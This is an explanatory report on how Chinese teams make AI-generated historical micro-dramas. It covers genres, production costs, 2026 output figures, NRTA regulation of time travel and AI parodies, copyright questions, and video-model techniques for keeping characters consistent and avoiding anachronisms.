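# Making Chinese historical dramas with AI: methods, costs and limits

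## What an AI historical drama is

An AI historical drama is a drama set in China's past that is made with AI-generated video instead of cameras, actors and sets. Its makers write a script, describe each shot to a video model (an AI system that generates video from text, images or other video), keep the results that work and edit them together. Small Chinese teams began making these dramas in large numbers in 2026. Most of the dramas they make are micro-dramas, serials made for phones that were already a large business in China when human actors played all the parts.

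A micro-drama has episodes of about one to two minutes, often around 100 to a season, in a vertical frame that suits a phone held in one hand. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a Peking University study of the industry and its workers, estimates that a viewer can finish a whole series in one to two hours. It traces the format's early popularity to couriers, whose breaks during the working day are mostly short. Chinese regulation uses a wider definition. National rules in force since 1 September 2026 cover any such drama with episodes shorter than 20 minutes, TechNode reported. Platforms set their own minimum episode length. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, raised its minimum from 45 seconds to one minute on 1 December, according to ITHome's *微信短剧审核新规* (2026).

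### Generated, filmed or drawn

Chinese crews now use AI at so many stages of production that "made with AI" can describe both filmed and fully generated dramas. According to an official survey summarised in *How AI is rewriting China's TV playbook* (Zhang and Bai, 2026), television producers use AI to help with scripts and location scouting, to save on background performers, and to correct colour and noise after the shoot. Dramas made this way are still filmed with live actors. In CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026), the director Hou Zuxin described a typical case, a generated opening shot of a coastline for a client who cannot afford to send a crew there. CNA explained that in the industry's statistics, an AI-generated title is one made entirely with AI, without cameras or live actors.

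A drama is harder to classify when the studio films a real person to generate a synthetic one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood fears an AI future. China is already living it* (2026), the actor Chen Yilong described licensing his face to a production company. He sits before a camera and looks angry or surprised on request, and the studio generates a "digital human" from the footage. This report counts such a drama as an AI drama because every picture in the finished work is synthetic.

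AI dramas also come in two styles, which 陳 distinguished in a February 2026 report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. AI comic dramas look like moving comic books, while lifelike AI dramas imitate live-action footage. In this report, "AI historical drama" means the lifelike kind, which is harder to get right because viewers accept a simplified face and flat armour on a drawn soldier but compare a lifelike one with filmed television.

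Lifelike drama overtook the comic style during the spring. HK01's *中國AI短劇半年湧現22萬部 98.7%無法回本新規加強監管* cites figures from DataEye, a Chinese market-data firm, showing that lifelike titles drew 17% of views in January, about 80% in April and May, and 68% in June. Counts of "AI dramas" usually include both styles, so a good part of any national total is animation.

### Four kinds of story

Reports on AI drama tend to classify any story in period costume as historical. That label covers four kinds of story, and only some of them show anything a viewer could look up in historical sources.

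The clearest examples of AI historical drama are about recorded events. One is *Huo Qubing*, a pair of short battle films from early 2026 about a Han general's campaign against the Xiongnu in the northern desert. *Wen Cangsheng* ("Asking the Common People"), a 26-minute film set during the Yellow Turban revolt at the end of the Eastern Han, is a less clear example because it mixes the revolt with a supernatural story.

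In a time-travel drama (*chuanyue* in Chinese), modern people arrive in a past dynasty, often to change what happened. The best-known AI example is *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, in which a five-member military unit lands in the Northern Song with its rifles. In a Ming series, a modern security guard wakes up as Li Jinglong, a much-disputed duke, and has to manage the founding emperor, the crown prince and the general Lan Yu. In *Yanbian Qingmei*, a quieter story, a museum worker finds herself in the Tang dynasty in 755 as the childhood sweetheart of Yan Jiming, for whom his uncle, the calligrapher Yan Zhenqing, would later write a famous lament. The An Lushan rebellion is about to break out, and she has to decide whether to try to save him.

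Some AI historical dramas are romances or palace intrigues set in a vague dynasty, with emperors, concubines and scheming sisters but no identifiable reign. NOWnews' *《霍去病》爆紅！全球5類當紅AI短劇 奇幻、都會經典元素1次看* listed several of these, most of them adapted from web novels full of fast reversals and humiliated rivals. By February, AI palace dramas had already drawn more than 210 million views on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, 陳 reported.

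The fourth kind is based on myth. *Beyond Wukong*, China's first AI-generated long-form drama, is based on an old sequel to *Journey to the West*, and its hero is a monkey born from stone. Its episodes run about 40 minutes, too long for a micro-drama. Other makers draw on the *Classic of Mountains and Seas*, an ancient compendium of strange lands and beasts, or on the fox spirits of *Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio*.

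This report counts two of these as historical: drama about recorded events, and time-travel drama set in an identifiable dynasty among recorded people or events. Both can contain historical errors. Vague-dynasty stories and myths belong only to the broader class of costume drama, which covers anything in premodern dress. They are useful evidence on technique but not on historical accuracy. A palace roof or a silk sleeve is equally hard for a video model to generate whether or not the setting is historical.

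Some dramas are hard to classify. In *The Wei Family's Wayward Son Becomes Chief Minister*, a time traveller rises through the imperial examinations to the top of the government. World Journal's *追劇追到查課本 這5部「AI歷史神劇」為何那麼火？* assigned a dynasty to each of the other four hits on its list but placed this one only in "ancient officialdom". It narrowly fails the test above, although viewers may well pick up ideas about how the examinations worked.

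The newspaper presented all five titles on that list as AI history dramas. The fuller plot summaries in World Journal's *AI短劇融合豐富歷史知識 觀眾邊追劇邊查典故* show that every plot depends on a modern person arriving in the past, so none is a straight retelling. The AI historical dramas that Chinese media describe as booming are mostly time-travel stories.

### What a filmed battle or court scene requires

Before video models, a producer who wanted to film a Song dynasty army had to hire extras. Each one needed a costume, some kind of armour, a weapon that was safe to swing, and crew to dress and direct him. Cavalry also required trained horses, riders and handlers. The crew needed open ground with nothing modern on the horizon, and after the shoot, effects artists had to turn a few hundred men into many thousands. A court scene needed fewer people but far more construction. The producer had to build a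 throne hall and its courtyards, fill them with furniture and lamps, and supply guards and rows of officials whose robes and hats matched their ranks.

All this is in addition to an ordinary film crew. According to 张 and colleagues, a filmed micro-drama employs 60 to 90 people, compared with 200 or more for a television series, but it still needs every department: direction, camera, lighting, costume and make-up, sound, production and set labour. The shoot usually lasts only five to ten days, so everything has to be ready on the first morning.

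Hengdian World Studios, in Zhejiang province, could supply most of it. The site has full-size palace sets, and local firms rent out costumes, props and equipment. About 90% of filmed costume micro-dramas are made there. But until June 2025, Hengdian reserved many of its best sets, including the palace complexes, for long-form productions. 张 and colleagues put the number of active performers there at around 8,000. Of these, 4,000 to 5,000 were ordinary extras, so a battle with 5,000 foot soldiers would have needed every ordinary extra.

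Filming a costume drama rarely made financial sense for a small producer. According to CNA, a filmed costume micro-drama takes two to three months to make and costs at least 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. War stories cost more than romances. One filmed micro-drama with battle scenes, explosions and specially dug trenches took three to five times as long to shoot as an ordinary one, according to etnet's *AI短劇快靚正，廣電總局為何仍力挺「真人」？* (2026).

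Modern stories were much easier to film. In Zhengzhou, the main centre for them, crews shot in idle shopping malls and detached villas that needed little conversion. 张 and colleagues found that urban romance made up 23.5% of micro-dramas in 2025, while period romance, a strong genre on television, made up only about 1% to 3%. They attributed this mix to what viewers wanted to watch on their phones. The cost of palace sets was probably also a factor.

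A video model removes nearly everything on this list, and the savings are largest for the scenes that used to cost the most. Some makers chose their subjects with this in mind. Yang Hanhan, who directed *Huo Qubing*, explained in World Journal's *破5億播放 AI短劇「霍去病」席捲全球* that she wanted a story with massed armies because AI has the advantage there.

### How many there are

Around 550,000 micro-dramas came out in China in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times the total for all of 2025. More than 94% of the 2026 releases were AI-made. Cao Shumin gave these figures in early November, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). Cao heads the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), which regulates Chinese broadcasting and online drama.

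These numbers imply some 32,000 titles for 2025, roughly consistent with the 3,000 or more a month that 张 and colleagues estimated. Output also grew within the year. CNA reported about 128,000 releases in the first quarter, over 95% of them AI-generated, up from close to zero a year earlier. The count reached 430,000 by the end of August (Global Times, *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan*, 2026) and 490,000 by the end of September (Global Times, *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality*, 2026). On those figures, October alone added about 60,000, or nearly 2,000 a day.

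*The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (闫, 2026) gives 86,000 live-action releases for the second quarter, which is too high to fit the other figures. If AI accounts for more than 94% of 550,000 titles, fewer than 33,000 were filmed in all ten months. The monthly counts in etnet, 1,934 live-action titles at the start of the year and 1,629 in June, also suggest about 5,000 a quarter. The 86,000 figure is either a mistake or a count of something else.

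AI titles also hold more places on popularity charts than they used to, though the available charts are not strictly comparable. They made up 38% of a top-100 list in January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry* (2026). By mid-September they held 77 of the top 99 places on the most-watched chart of Hongguo, the largest outlet, according to UDN's *去年整年13倍！今年前8月陸上線43萬部微短劇 AI劇占逾9成*.

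Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 550,000 titles are historical. The national figures sort titles by how they were made, not by when they are set. The closest figure comes from the genre breakdown by 张 and colleagues, in which palace stories made up 6.4% of micro-dramas in 2025. That share is a poor basis for estimating the number of AI historical dramas (it would give about 35,000), because it predates the surge of AI work and because palace stories are often set in a vague dynasty and so don't count as historical. A few AI historical dramas have become enormous hits, but it is not known how common the rest are.

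### The platforms, the regulator and the year 2026

Hongguo, ByteDance's free micro-drama app, had 168 million daily users in July, according to Xinhua. ByteDance also owns Douyin and makes Seedance, a leading video model. Its rival Kuaishou has a video app and a video model, Kling. Tencent distributes micro-dramas through WeChat and its video services.

The NRTA writes the rules for all of them, decides which dramas need an official licence before release, and orders periodic clean-ups. It accepts AI drama but prefers live action. Global Times reported that Wang Xiaoliang, the NRTA's head of online programmes, called live action the main force of premium work at a briefing in September and promised it strong support.

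The main events of the year, in order:

- January: DataEye counts 14,634 new AI dramas in the month, comic-style work included, as World Journal reported. At about this time Hongguo gives AI drama its own section in the app.
- March: *Huo Qubing* has spread widely by the start of the month. Lifelike drama reaches nearly 65% of new titles in DataEye's figures, and the press reports that Hongguo has suspended many live-action projects.
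- April: the National Film Administration licenses China's first AI-generated feature for cinemas, a science-fiction film from Bona Film Group.
- 24 June: the NRTA publishes draft rules that sort micro-dramas into three classes by budget and subject, described in Global Times' *China releases draft regulation on micro-drama development*.
- 22 August: *Armed into the Song Dynasty* begins its run. *Beyond Wukong* follows on 31 August, on Mango TV and then on satellite television.
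- 1 September: the new rules take effect, the first national regulation written specifically for micro-dramas. Later in the month Tencent opens a platform for AI short drama.
- 23 October: Bona's *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, billed as China's first AI feature for cinemas, opens.
- 1 November: the NRTA starts a two-month clean-up of micro-dramas.
- 1 December: NRTA officials tell the platforms to cut sharply the share of several formula plots, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方加强微短剧治理*. Time travel, the premise of all five of the hits that World Journal had picked out, is among them.

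## Choosing a story and staying within the rules on history

A maker can base a story on a book that is out of copyright, a web novel whose author agrees to an adaptation, or the life of a real person about whom little evidence survives. The maker must then decide whether the characters can change historical events. Chinese regulators have objected to some such changes since 2011, but they have banned less than headlines at the time suggested.

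### Old books, web novels and gaps in the record

Zhang Yiwu, a professor of Chinese literature at Peking University, told Global Times that the classics appeal to makers because many are in the public domain, which leaves more freedom to adapt them than a modern book would, and because generations of readers have tested their plots. A small team that starts from the Monkey King also does not have to explain who he is. Zhang was talking about literature, but the dynastic histories are in the public domain too.

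This freedom has limits, and Zhang said that using AI does not excuse plagiarism. A sixteenth-century novel may be free to use while a television series based on it is not. Zhu Ge, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily (2026) that taking original images from a series without permission infringes copyright, however short the clip and even if the owner loses no money. She also said that an author's moral rights never expire in China. These include the right to protect a work from distortion, so a maker who distorts a very old book could still break the law. It is unclear who would sue on behalf of a long-dead novelist. Zhu suggested that a public or collective body might sometimes have to, and said the rules needed more work.

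A maker who adapts a web novel needs the author's agreement but starts with a long modern plot. World Journal's *司機、寶媽6素人 搓出120億爆火短劇* traced *Armed into the Song Dynasty* to a novel by Cha Gen'er, an English teacher who started posting it on 18 February 2026, when he had free time over Spring Festival. He chose the Song because such a rich and cultivated dynasty had left so many regrets. The greatest was the Jingkang disaster of 1127, when Jin invaders carried off the emperor and his father. The novel appeared on Tomato, ByteDance's fiction platform, and the drama followed six months later on ByteDance's Hongguo, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI短剧“降智”争议下《持械入宋》中国爆红播放量破120亿*. Three teams decided to adapt the novel, so each had rivals with the same story. Zhang Hansheng, who leads the most successful team, looks through large numbers of novels and dramas every day for his next story.

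A drama adapted from an unfinished novel can run out of plot, as happened with *Mao Xing Langya*, a filmed micro-drama about a time traveller in the Southern Qi, a short-lived dynasty of the late fifth century. The novelist researched carefully and wrote slowly, so the makers had to invent the later part of the first series and all of the second. In a review carried by HK01, *古裝短劇《冒姓琅琊2》妙用AI生成大場面 誅殺前朝宗室過程殘忍*, the reviewer noticed that the sequel dropped the long debates over classical texts that had been a highlight of the original, and guessed that the writers did not know enough to attempt them.

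When the historical record has a gap, the maker has a real person, a date and an ending to work with, and few known facts to contradict in between. The best example is *Yanbian Qingmei*, the Tang drama about Yan Zhenqing's nephew. Its maker, who works under the name Wanwan, also did not have to buy any rights, because she adapted her own serial novel, *Yan Sanlang Thinks I Don't Like Him*. According to a column in Lianhe Zaobao, she told viewers that the novel, script and character designs were all original, and has applied for copyright.

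### Whether the characters may change the outcome

The hero of a time-travel drama usually knows what is about to happen, so the writer has to decide how useful that knowledge will be.

In *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, the five soldiers try to prevent the Jingkang disaster. The story limits their advantages to keep this difficult. According to UDN, they run out of ammunition, have to mend broken guns with Song materials, and make the court suspicious when they are too successful in battle. The hero of the Ming series about Li Jinglong has the smaller aim of saving himself and his family.

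Plots like these appeal to people who wish history had gone differently. They are also easy to prolong, because once the heroes have changed one event, the writer no longer has to follow the recorded sequence. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* had reached about 1,000 episodes by early November. The drawback is that each change leaves later episodes with fewer events that a viewer could check.

*Mao Xing Langya 2* takes a middle course. Its hero marries a princess and governs a large region, but he does not try to alter events. He watches the emperor kill relatives who might threaten the throne, including children of seven or eight. HK01's reviewer admired this but saw a commercial problem, since few viewers know anything about the Southern Qi and the plot contains no famous event. To address this, the writers brought in Zu Chongzhi, a mathematician viewers remember from school textbooks.

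*Yanbian Qingmei* keeps the historical outcome. Li Youwei, the museum worker, is engaged to Yan Jiming and knows that he will die in the An Lushan rebellion within months. The early episodes follow their life together. Then the rebels reach Changshan, which his father, Yan Gaoqing, is holding for the dynasty. An Lushan uses the captured son to try to make the father surrender, but neither gives in and both die, which matches World Journal's summary of the historical account. The heroine has no "golden finger", the web-novel term for a special power that lets a protagonist fix everything. Because she knows he will die and cannot save him, ordinary scenes become a countdown to his death. In the exchange that viewers quote most, she asks what to do if she cannot find him, and he tells her to look for him in the histories.

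The main source on Yan Jiming, *Draft of a Requiem to My Nephew*, contains little detail about him. His uncle Yan Zhenqing wrote it after recovering the young man's skull. The manuscript has 234 characters, many of them crossed out or corrected. According to Takoe Kino (2026), a Russian-language site, only 16 describe what Yan Jiming was like. They describe him as outstanding from birth and virtuous from an early age, and compare him to a precious vessel in the ancestral temple and to orchids and jade in the courtyard. Elsewhere his uncle records that the father fell and the son died. None of this shows how Yan Jiming talked or whom he loved. Takoe Kino reported that Wanwan treated this gap as creative freedom.

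Wanwan left the ending unchanged but invented the engagement, and some viewers found details such as embraces in the street too modern. According to 許, in *85後女生自學AI不到半年 獨力製作歷史短劇播放量破億成現象爆款*, she wrote the script herself but asked an AI system whether the plot made sense and whether scenes such as a Tang drinking game fitted the period. After the series became a hit, she made a video with a museum in Xi'an in which her dead hero, Yan Jiming, returns after a thousand years.

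### The 2011 criticism of time travel

Regulators first objected to time-travel drama before AI was used to make it. On 31 March 2011 the State Administration of Radio, Film and Television, the NRTA's predecessor, complained in a statement that such dramas "lack positive thoughts and meaning". It said some "casually make up myths, have monstrous and weird plots, use absurd tactics" and even promote superstition and fatalism. These passages come from a New York Times report quoted by Dowbrigade (2011) in the blog post *Once Upon a Time in China*.

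The next day Li Jingsheng, a senior official at the agency, told a meeting of television directors that inventing characters and sending them back and forth through time disrespected historical events. Peking University's *Taming the time travels* (2011) linked the criticism to a wave of time-travel series. One of them, *The Palace*, had topped the national ratings for 16 days in a row earlier that year. culture360's *China bans Time travels (in film and on television)* (2011) quoted the regulator's complaint that producers were treating serious history "in a frivolous way", which "should by no means be encouraged anymore".

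The quoted wording only discourages time travel, though culture360, as its title shows, and many others took it for a ban. Despite its headline, Backstage's *China Bans Time Travel Films and Shows* described the statement as guidance and "not a black-and-white ban", though likely to make producers censor themselves. Many did, and World Journal recalled that crews moved their stories to invented dynasties, or explained the journey as a dream or as a novel that a character was writing. Five years later, officials drew up an eight-page list of forbidden television content and again considered time travel inappropriate, according to Fortune's *China's TV is going dark as censorship runs riot* (2016). Both texts were about television, and time travel still appeared in the micro-dramas of 2026.

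### AI reworkings of the classics

In December 2024 the NRTA issued a notice, which it called "management tips", about short clips that used AI to alter famous television series. Clips turned *Empresses in the Palace*, a drama about rival concubines, into a gunfight and showed Lin Daiyu, the frail heroine of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, boxing. According to Global Times' *Chinese radio and TV admin orders cleanup of AI-generated parodies* (2024), the main complaints were that the clips contradicted the spirit of the originals, blurred the line between real and fake, and might infringe copyright.

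Despite its mild name, the notice required provincial bureaus to make short-video platforms in their area find and remove the clips, restrict and monitor the AI tools available there, and label AI-generated content prominently, Legal Daily (2024) reported. Platforms also had to set up a workable review process and adjust their recommendation algorithms so that fewer people saw infringing clips, according to People's Daily.

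A month-long campaign followed on 1 January 2026. Its main targets were AI alterations of television productions based on the Four Great Classical Novels, history, the revolution or the lives of heroes (CGTN, 2025). Platforms had to delete clips that seriously departed from the original's spirit and characters, or that promoted violence or vulgarity. The NRTA also targeted distortions of Chinese culture that misled people about history. Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos and penalised over 100 accounts. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026) reported that the total had reached nearly 29,000 by the end of March and that the effort was continuing.

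Both measures bind the platforms and affect makers when a platform deletes their work. They target altered material from existing productions. A new drama generated from the text of *Journey to the West* therefore seems to fall outside them, unless its pictures copy a well-known series, as critics say an AI *Dream of the Red Chamber* did. A commentator in People's Daily insisted that the campaign was not a blanket ban on fan works and cited one he liked, in which hobbyists had used AI to give the characters in Chinese state television's old *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* more historically accurate armour and robes.

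### The war against Japan

The guidance of July 2025 is more specific, and it applies most directly to the plots that AI drama favours. Sixth Tone's *Fantastical, False, and Absurd* (2025) reports that more than ten micro-dramas about the war had been released in four months as the 80th anniversary of its end approached. In *Back to 1944: Fighting in Northeast China*, a man from 2024 travels to the front, commands troops with the help of a drone, and uses a 4G signal in a forest to stream a video of Japan's surrender. Heroes in other dramas came back to life after being shot or held off the enemy with home-made slingshots.

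On 21 July the NRTA issued another set of management tips, this time for micro-dramas about the war. According to HK01, it told makers not to graft modern technology or skills crudely onto real wartime situations, give heroes extraordinary powers, or show feats that defy military common sense. It also told them to stop making "our side superhuman and the enemy stupid" and not to reduce a national struggle to one person's revenge.

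The notice made broadcasting regulators at every level responsible for supervision and required the companies that produce, show and promote these dramas to vet them more strictly. HK01's account mentions no specific penalty, but a small maker still has little choice but to comply, because a platform can refuse to show the drama.

Even for this war, the guidance does not rule out time travel. A list of selected micro-dramas published in September 2025 by the Shaanxi Radio and Television Bureau includes one in which a young gamer at an immersive play repeatedly slips back to 1938 and comes away with more respect for what happened. In another, students in 2025 use a radio to help a group of soldiers in 1939 escape danger. The bureau had given guidance to the makers of the second drama, so modern characters can apparently help in small ways as long as they do not change the outcome of the war.

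Officials have been more relaxed about earlier dynasties. In *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, a modern squad takes rifles to the Northern Song, a plot with much of what the war guidance criticised. Yet the Communist Party's propaganda department in Jiangxi province praised it on 7 November 2026 for its rigorous content, Lianhe Zaobao reported. World Journal concluded that regulators do not reject time travel altogether but may become much stricter when a plot touches certain major events. That fits the record up to November, but the 1 December instructions to cut back on formula plots may leave less room for time travel in any period.

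### Why makers change names

*Armed into the Song Dynasty* renames the poet Li Qingzhao as "Li Qingtang" and calls the states of the period the eastern, southern, western and northern "realms". Its princess, Zhao Yining, is a version of the historical Princess Maode. Its prince, Zhao Jiu, or "Zhao the Ninth", is presumably Zhao Gou, the emperor's ninth son, who later founded the Southern Song. The disguises are thin, and World Journal reports that the hero even greets the poet as "Sister Qingzhao".

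World Journal blamed the new names on censorship but cited neither the makers nor the regulator. No general rule seems to require them, since *Yanbian Qingmei* keeps the real names of Yan Jiming and his family. The closest documented restriction is in the 2016 television list, which according to Fortune barred programmes that glorify ethnic wars or dynastic conquests of other countries. A drama about the Song fighting its neighbours could come close to breaking that rule, and using vague "realms" would reduce the risk. This would not explain why the makers renamed a poet. They may have wanted more freedom to invent her dialogue, but that is also a guess.

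There is better evidence on why AI dramas fail review. Qin Zijian told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that nearly 70% of the AI dramas his company made in March and April 2026 did not pass, and that the whole industry was in the same position. His team found that some of the rejected titles were fantasy or suspense stories with too much blood and violence, or with sensitive subject matter. Others were lifelike dramas in which the lead's face turned into a celebrity's halfway through. The fantasy problem started with the choice of story, because scripts adapted from web novels were already full of wild plots. Qin did not mention altered history, though "sensitive" subject matter could include it. These are also the company's own explanations, and the reviewers might have given different ones.

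### Whether the limits protect history

The NRTA's argument is mainly about young viewers. In a 2025 notice, it warned that absurd plots turn war dramas into memes, "eroding the seriousness of historical memory" and harming young people's values. It also asked makers for careful historical detail, so it was not simply trying to stop them from using the war. A father in Shaanxi gave People's Daily an example of what worries officials. His ten-year-old son described seeing Cao Cao, the warlord of the Three Kingdoms story, fire a Gatling gun at his rival Liu Bei, and the father said the boy sometimes believes such things. He added that older spoofs had obvious joins and swapped faces, while the new ones look natural. One boy's experience is weak evidence of a general harm, but the father's comparison illustrates a real difference between AI video and earlier parody.

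The same limits can make dramas less accurate. When producers responded to the 2011 criticism by inventing dynasties, they removed names and dates that viewers could have checked. Renaming does this on a smaller scale, because a viewer who hears about a war with the "northern realm" has to find out elsewhere which state that was. Makers worried about treating real history carelessly can most easily avoid trouble by leaving it out. But a changed name also reminds viewers that the woman on the screen is partly invented, which they might forget if she were called Li Qingzhao.

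The measures on AI reworkings instead protect faithfulness to a television series and the book it is based on, which can differ from history. *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* is a novel written more than a thousand years after the events it describes, and the hobbyists who corrected the armour in the television series made it more accurate by departing from the original. During the argument of 2011, a Xinhua correspondent quoted by Peking University defended time-travel drama by saying that nobody should take it for a history textbook. That defence is harder to make for *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, which the Jiangxi propaganda department praised partly for its historical detail.

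## Designing the characters, costumes and palaces

A team designs each face, costume and hall before generating any video, and supplies the approved pictures again for every shot. Without them, a video model prompted twice for a minister in purple may produce two different-looking ministers in different shades of purple.

### From script to asset library

Software now does most of the sorting of a script into characters, places and shots. In the workflow 陳 described, the team loads the script onto a platform, where an AI system lists the characters, describes how each one looks, and then lists the places. The team generates a picture of each character and corrects it by editing the description, or prompt. The software then divides the scenes into shots and writes one video prompt for each shot, including any dialogue, which the team can use to generate the clips.

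The Chinese technology company 360 opened its Nano platform for public testing in January 2026. Nano combines script breakdown, storyboarding and image generation, according to udn's *成本僅花1萬4千元！這部大陸AI短劇創5億播放量 網友驚呼「背脊發涼」*. Yang Hanhan used it to make the pictures and video for *Huo Qubing* and edited them in a separate program, all within 48 hours. Toonflow, an open-source tool, starts one step earlier by turning a novel into a script.

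A historical drama needs more care at this stage than a modern one. If the script says only that a furious minister enters, the software has to make up his age, rank, robe and hat. Invented details like these matter little in an office romance, but in a historical drama each one can be wrong for the period. The team can prevent many errors by specifying the year, the character's rank and the occasion before it generates the first picture.

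Correcting the pictures takes longer than generating them. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes artists at Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, trying several costumes on the female lead of a romance. They added instructions such as "simulate natural daylight" and "preserve natural imperfections" to make her look less artificial. The studio's platform has a shared asset library, which stores approved reference images of characters, places, objects and lighting setups for later scenes and productions. A plug-in also lets users position people and objects in three-dimensional space to give the model the layout of the shot.

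Zhang and Bai report that the team behind the myth drama *Beyond Wukong* built a library of 340 character assets and 285 scene assets, and plans to reuse them in the remaining episodes and possibly a second season. A court drama would probably need a similar range, since a general who appears in armour, court dress and mourning clothes needs an approved picture of each. If a team approves a hat from the wrong dynasty, reuse will repeat the mistake in every later shot of that character.

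### How reference images keep a design the same

Video models generate short clips. Seedance 2.0 produces 4 to 15 seconds at a time and accepts up to nine reference images per request, according to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's technical report. A 100-second episode therefore takes at least seven clips. A written description is too loose to keep a character looking the same in all of them, because thousands of different faces would fit "a stern minister of fifty".

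*ABot-World-0* (2026), a paper on a model for interactive video worlds, explains one way in which a picture can do this job:

1. An encoder compresses the reference images into tokens, which are small bundles of numbers, in the same format as the tokens for the video frames.
2. The model puts the reference tokens in front of the video tokens and gives them negative time positions, which mark them as standing outside the action.
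3. As the model generates the video, each video token draws information from the reference tokens through attention, a calculation that weighs how relevant each token is to the others.
4. The reference tokens draw nothing from the video, so a mistake in a generated frame cannot alter the stored face.

Commercial models may differ in the details.

Some teams instead generate the opening frame of each shot as a still picture and then animate it. *Mise-en-Video* (2026) points out that this guarantees consistency only among the opening frames. The minister's robe may match the other shots at first, then change as he turns round. Other methods train a model on several shots together so that it learns how they relate. These methods keep people and places more consistent, but most accept only text as guidance, which gives a designer less control.

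Without a lasting reference, a character's appearance soon starts to change. In tests for *UnityShots* (2026), systems with no memory of earlier shots changed characters' hairlines, clothing and skin tones from the second shot onward, even though the prompt stayed the same. *Memento* (2026) found large changes of identity at scene transitions in one rival system, especially when the viewpoint or background changed. Both papers were promoting their own remedies, but they describe the same fault. *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey of memory in video models, says the most direct solution is to keep evidence of a person's identity as a long-range anchor. It adds that long sequences also need a way to update or discard old references. Otherwise, a general who loses his helmet in one scene could be wearing it again in the next.

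Reference images reduce unwanted changes in characters and settings between shots, but do not eliminate them. *MultiShotMaster* (2025) tested two earlier models by giving them pictures of the subjects and backgrounds and generating each shot separately. The people still varied between shots, and the models did not fully preserve the backgrounds.

Current commercial models do better. *MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept several references. Some of the researchers belong to the team behind Kling, one of the models tested, but Seedance 2.0 came first overall. Seedance scored 4.85 out of 5 for preserving details and 4.64 for attaching the right features, actions and voices to the right person. An AI judge gave these scores, and its preferences agreed closely with those of human viewers.

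Several of the faults that Zhang and colleagues found would matter in a throne room:

- A model can mistake three views of one minister for three ministers.
- It can swap faces or clothes between characters, and consistency fell as the references became more complex.
- It can paste the reference picture into the scene so rigidly that the figure looks cut out. Automatic similarity scores reward this, so the researchers multiplied them by a naturalness factor between 0 and 1. One open-source model then fell from fifth place to eighth.
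- Models followed instructions about clothing and action less reliably than instructions about the setting.

*Kaleido* (2025) attributes some of the confusion between subjects to how models combine reference images, and gives the references their own position codes to keep them apart. ByteDance also lists consistency among several subjects as a weakness of Seedance 2.0. In its own tests of animating still pictures, 91% of clips scored at least 3 out of 5 for preserving the source image, but only 39% scored 4 or more. Makers can reduce the risk of confusing characters by putting fewer important people in each shot.

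Platform companies claim to have made more progress on keeping characters consistent than the research suggests. 古 (2026) reported in *纳米漫剧流水线首批接入Seedance 2.0* that Nano's nine-panel grid of camera positions helped one production do this. That production was a two-dimensional animation, in which faces have far fewer details to keep consistent.

### Why different people get the same face

A court scene can also fail because its officials look too alike. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested image models on 1,200 prompts for groups of two to seven people and measured how reliably the faces in a picture were all different. Among the 2025 models tested, Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 49.0%, Google's Nano Banana 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 85.1%. Further training raised another model's score from 48.2% to 98.6%, so the fault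 can be fixed. But when the training penalised only duplicates within a picture, the same faces began to recur across different pictures. A filmmaker who generates characters one by one could miss that problem until the characters appear in a scene together.

Image models also tend to generate young faces. All those examined in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) produced too many people under 40 when the prompt gave no age. Most favoured white faces, though about 90% of the faces from Tencent's Hunyuan were Asian. For a council of elderly ministers, the team should specify each man's age, build and beard, and compare the portraits side by side before approving any.

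### Why models get the past wrong

A model learns what a "Song dynasty official" looks like from pictures labelled that way. Some are museum photographs, but many are probably television stills, game art and portraits of people in modern versions of old dress. Palaces have a similar problem. The Forbidden City in Beijing dates from the early fifteenth century, but tourists photograph it constantly and crews film many costume dramas in Hengdian's copy of it, so a model could easily learn that every Chinese palace looks like this. Companies rarely publish their training data, so this explanation is an inference from the models' mistakes.

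*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) is the most direct test. It combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first, in prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". Three image models, SDXL (2023), Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) and FLUX.1 Schnell (2024), each made ten pictures per prompt, or 30,000 in all. A language model listed possible anachronisms, and three AI models that can interpret images voted on whether each picture contained them.

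Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms in 20% of its pictures set in the nineteenth century and 25% of those set in the 1930s. Clothing errors were the most common. Headphones and other audio devices were rarer, but they appeared very consistently in pictures of people listening to music, apparently because the activity in the prompt outweighed the date. These rates are approximate, because the automatic method agreed with human judges only 75% of the time.

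The models also associated historical periods with particular artistic media. A classifier labelled 93% of SDXL's seventeenth-century pictures as engravings, and requests for photorealism reduced this only to 83%. A date in a prompt can therefore make images for a lifelike drama look like old prints. All three models are two or three years old, none generates video, and the prompts did not mention China.

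*CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer video models with prompts about the customs of 12 countries, including China. Three people from each country rated a sample of the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three commercial models scored between 0.70 and 0.77 for showing the right cultural elements, and the four open-source models scored between 0.36 and 0.49. The models did better on objects, clothing and buildings than on rituals. They did worst on visible writing, where the best score was 0.43, which is a problem for dramas that show name boards, banners and imperial edicts. The study did not include Seedance.

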